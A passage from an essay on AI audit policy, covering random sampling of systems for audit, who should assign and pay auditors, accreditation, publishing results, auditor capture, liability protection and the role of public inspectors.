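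Random selection can also pick only from systems on a list. In the EU, a regulator could draw its sample from the database of high-risk systems, but a product won't be there if its seller has decided that the law doesn't cover it. To find such products, the regulator could ask a random sample of employers what software they use.

There are so few frontier developers that auditors should visit all of them and sample their claims and records, rather than sample companies. The auditor should choose which claims and records to check, because OpenAI selected the first batch of transcripts it gave METR, and that batch turned out to be inadequate.

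### Before or after release?

An audit before release can stop a dangerous product from reaching anyone, but it also delays good products and can't show how people will use a product. An audit after release can examine real use, such as whether recruiters read past the tenth name, but by then the product may already have harmed some people.

It seems sensible to audit before release when a mistake could be catastrophic or irreversible, as with a model that might help someone build a biological weapon. For most other systems, the company could file its self-assessment before release and face a possible audit at any time afterwards. Hiring software is a borderline case because a later audit can't restore the interviews that rejected applicants missed. A regulator could therefore audit new hiring products more often in their first few months.

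One audit is not enough for software that keeps changing. Berendt and colleagues recommend periodic re-audits, and some commercial schemes already include repeat tests. Desai describes a new offering, from the American accountants' institute and a company called AIUC, that combines an ordinary examination of a client's controls with quarterly tests of its AI agents.

### Who assigns and pays the auditor?

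In Gujarat, auditors reported far more truthfully after researchers assigned them at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. The closest proposal for AI is the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, published in September 2026. It calls for Congress to create a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditing firms, collect fees from the industry and assign an auditor to each audit. Developers would no longer choose their auditors, so an auditor would not lose work by displeasing a developer.

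The proposal's main weakness is that its fees are optional. Companies that expect to do well would probably join, while those with something to hide could stay out, much like the New York employers who paid for bias audits and then declined to post them. A mandatory levy would avoid this. If an audit costs the €60,000 estimated earlier for a notified body's review, 50 audits would cost €3 million, or €3,000 for each of the 1,000 systems. The regulator could charge large sellers more and small ones less.

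Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls the current funding of independent assessors of frontier models "brittle and unsustainable", because many are small organisations that could easily become dependent on the companies they assess. A central fund would help these assessors even if there were too few to assign at random.

### Who decides that an auditor is good enough?

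ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard from 2025, is an obvious starting point for accreditation. It applies to bodies that certify companies' AI management systems (their policies and procedures for governing AI) under a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42001. It adds AI-specific requirements, such as what auditors must know, to the general rules for certification bodies. An accreditation body can use it to decide whether a certifier is competent to judge a company's procedures. A certifier that meets the standard may still be unable to measure the bias in a ranking or get past a frontier model's safeguards, so accreditation for testing products would need further standards.

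Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) give the most detailed account of what people in the field think of accreditation. For *Going pro?*, a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, they interviewed 15 auditors, evaluators, trainers and experts on standards about turning AI assurance into a profession. The interviewees agreed that an auditor needs technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of managing risk, but disagreed about how much of each is needed and how to apply it. They generally supported certifying individuals and accrediting teams but differed on who should do it, and some feared that certificates would not make auditors' methods more consistent or effective.

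They also disagreed about technical standards. Some wanted standards to make audits clearer and more consistent, while others found that in practice standards often limit what an auditor looks at.

Groves and colleagues conclude that accreditation is "not a silver bullet" and recommend certificates in separate tracks, so that someone could qualify to audit systems in finance without claiming to understand social media. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar scheme for frontier auditors, with several tiers and endorsements for specialities. Groves and colleagues also want the auditing profession to develop its own ethical culture, and they suggest that buyers of AI could create demand for audits where the law doesn't. Their study draws on only 15 interviews, so it is better evidence of what practitioners disagree about than of how many hold each view.

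Strict entry requirements could make the shortage of auditors worse. NTIA's *Ecosystem Requirements* warns that overly concentrated or stringent credentials could artificially limit the supply of evaluators. But without any requirements, careful auditors have to compete with careless ones who charge less. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) makes this point and argues that a credible market also protects auditors who do the work properly. The auditor who wrote it has an interest in saying so, but Gujarat's cheap pollution reports support his argument.

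A regulator could start with modest entry requirements and then judge auditors by their results. An auditor would lose its accreditation if back-checks repeatedly contradicted its findings, whatever its qualifications. Judging results is harder for frontier models, where two competent auditors may reasonably disagree. The think tank interface has asked the EU's AI Office to accredit frontier-model evaluators, and wants public grants and competitions to increase their number. In California, Governor Newsom asked a group of experts to advise by November 2026 on whether to set standards for an adequate audit, and whether the most powerful developers should have to let evaluators work inside the company, according to *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026).

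### What to publish and who must act

Few applicants or employers will read a long audit report, and a full one may contain trade secrets. Langenbucher proposes that auditors disclose their testing methods and standards in aggregate, and that each audited system get a compact public certificate or score. These would be easy to use, but a score alone omits the detail that matters most to some readers. The public entry for hiring software should at least give the company's claims, the version tested, the auditor's result for each claim, and anything the auditor could not examine. The Center for Democracy and Technology (2025) also wants auditors to disclose their assumptions.

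The regulator should publish the results of the whole sample too, including the audits that found no problems. An employer could then learn that, say, a fifth of self-declarations in this market are wrong, and might question its own supplier more closely.

Someone also has to act on the findings. Langenbucher suggests a body within the company like a board's audit committee, but with members who can translate between lawyers and engineers. The regulator should receive the full report when the company does and have a deadline for responding. For the ranking software, the regulator might give the seller 30 days to fix the fault or withdraw the product, and then have the same claim retested.

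A bad result for the sample as a whole should also have consequences. If the estimated error rate for hiring systems stayed near 20% for two years, the European Commission would have good reason to use its power to require that notified bodies assess them. If the rate fell to 2%, the Commission could keep self-assessment for hiring systems and send the auditors to check other types of system.

### Audits that lend false credibility

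The most serious objection is that a bad audit can be worse than none, because it makes people trust the product more. Desai, who sells audits, accepts that customers may mistake a favourable report on a narrow question for an endorsement of the whole system. There is evidence of this problem in hiring, where a Stanford study found that tools could pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role (reported in Dunham, 2026, *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*).

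A hiring tool can pass overall and still fail for one role. Suppose 300 Black and 300 white people apply for warehouse jobs, and the tool shortlists 150 of each. For engineering jobs, it shortlists 10 of 100 Black applicants and 20 of 100 white applicants. Overall, it shortlists 40% of Black applicants and 42.5% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.94, which is above the usual threshold of 0.8. For engineering jobs alone, the ratio is 0.5, which is well below it.

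An auditor would probably look at each type of job if free to choose the tests, but not if required only to confirm the company's overall ratio. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026, treats such problems as design flaws in audit schemes. It warns that a poorly built scheme could miss the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or "do more to protect AI companies than people". Its example is New York's hiring law, whose scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

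Better audit design can reduce the danger that companies will use audits to make their systems look safer than they are, but it won't remove it. A rule against advertising a system as "audited" without stating what the auditor checked would help. Random sampling would also help, because most systems would never be audited and companies would have fewer audits to advertise.

### The cost to small companies

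Business groups worry about small firms. Testifying for the US Chamber of Commerce, Tomkowitz (2026) told New York's city council that its proposed AI laws could impose significant compliance burdens without matching benefits for consumers (*Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*). The Chamber also objected to making businesses comply with standards that nobody had yet written. The testimony addressed a package of AI bills, not audits in particular, but both complaints would apply to a rule requiring every seller to hire an auditor.

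Sampling addresses much of the complaint about cost, because a small seller pays a levy of perhaps a few thousand euros instead of €60,000 for an audit. The seller must still write specific claims and keep records, which takes staff time, though a company that tests its software properly will already have most of this material. A seller drawn at random for an audit will also lose some working days to the auditors' questions. The regulator could limit this by not drawing the same small company two years in a row, but a company that knows it won't be audited next year has less reason to be careful.

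The Chamber is right that standards are unfinished. If nobody has decided what ratio is acceptable, an auditor can check whether a company's claim is true but can't fairly fail the system. A regulator could start by auditing whether companies' claims are true and add pass marks later.

### Auditors captured by their clients

Close ties to AI companies may affect what auditors report even when nobody pays for a good result. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026) called on frontier developers to let outside organisations work inside their companies. The signatories want these evaluators to keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the developer, and accept no payment that depends on their findings. They also want each developer to admit several organisations and let them publish their disagreements, which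 would make an unusually lenient evaluator easier to spot.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, the behavioural scientist Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) doubts that the forum's own members are independent, because many of its twelve organisations draw on the same charitable funders and people move between them and the industry. The head of one member, Guidelight, used to be a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI.

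*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds that the forum's detailed independence rules overlook recent employment at the audited company, past consulting and pending job offers, and don't require donors to disclose their stakes in AI companies. In one hypothetical case, a developer offers an evaluator a job at four times his salary while he is still evaluating the company. The rules also can't stop an evaluator from softening a report in the hope of being invited back.

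None of this proves that any evaluator has softened a finding, and former employees of AI companies often understand the systems best. But the worry about losing future invitations is realistic, and METR admitted to a similar one when it wrote about OpenAI. Disclosure won't solve this, because the pressure comes from the developer's power to refuse access. A legal right of access, combined with a neutral body assigning evaluators, would remove that power. Job offers need a separate rule, such as California's ban on negotiating jobs during an audit, ideally with a waiting period afterwards.

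### Should a good audit protect a company in court?

Legislators can encourage companies to volunteer for audits by offering legal protection in return. Early versions of California's SB 813, in 2025, would have let a developer defend itself against claims for injury or property damage by showing that a private body had certified its model. The argument for such a defence is that few companies will pay for a demanding audit and reveal their secrets without getting something in return. Companies also can't easily predict what a court will consider reasonable care in such a new field, and a certificate would give them some certainty.

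The argument against protecting certified developers from lawsuits is stronger than the argument for it. People sue after something has gone wrong, which often means that the auditor missed a fault. A victim would lose compensation because of a mistake by a firm that the developer had chosen and paid. Developers would also look for the auditor most likely to grant the certificate. The enacted law only lets a court consider an audit as evidence, but it still rewards a careful company, because a thorough and honest audit is good evidence of care.

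Auditors may need some legal protection. Brundage and colleagues propose "safe harbors" for good-faith auditing and safety research, provided that the auditor follows established best practice and victims still have someone to sue. By contrast, some scholars of financial markets would hold auditors liable for a client's misconduct even if the auditors had not been careless. Langenbucher considers this unsuitable for AI, where the rules are still unsettled. Holding auditors liable only for their own carelessness seems a reasonable middle course, since it gives them a reason to be careful without making them liable for every catastrophe a client might cause.

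### Should public inspectors do the work instead?

If private auditors need so much supervision, governments could send their own inspectors. Government inspectors have no clients to please, and they can have powers that no contract provides, such as entering premises and ordering a product off the market. They would also report directly to someone with a duty to act.

One difficulty is that regulators may lack the necessary skills. New York's enforcement department, for example, missed nearly all the problems that state auditors found in the same bias audits. Governments would also have to compete with AI companies for staff. At the earlier estimate of 40 working days per review, auditing all 1,000 systems every year would take 200 inspectors.

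Another difficulty is that government auditors may not be politically independent. The clearinghouse proposal favors independent federal agencies in principle, but argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened their independence and expertise. It therefore recommends private auditors under government oversight. The government's restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 illustrate the problem. Anthropic objected that rival models could do the same things and that officials had shown almost none of their evidence. An opinion article, the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026), complains that there was "no neutral way to settle" the dispute. A government that buys AI, promotes the industry and quarrels with particular developers is not obviously more impartial than a private auditor.

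Governments could use both private auditors and public inspectors, with the inspectors checking the auditors' work. If private auditors examined 50 systems a year and inspectors repeated 10 of those audits, chosen at random, the repeat audits would take 400 days of work, or two people working full-time. The inspectors could also take over any case in which an auditor found serious danger or a company refused to cooperate. Two inspectors are much easier to recruit than 200, but a government that wanted neutral findings would still have to protect them from being dismissed for unwelcome conclusions.
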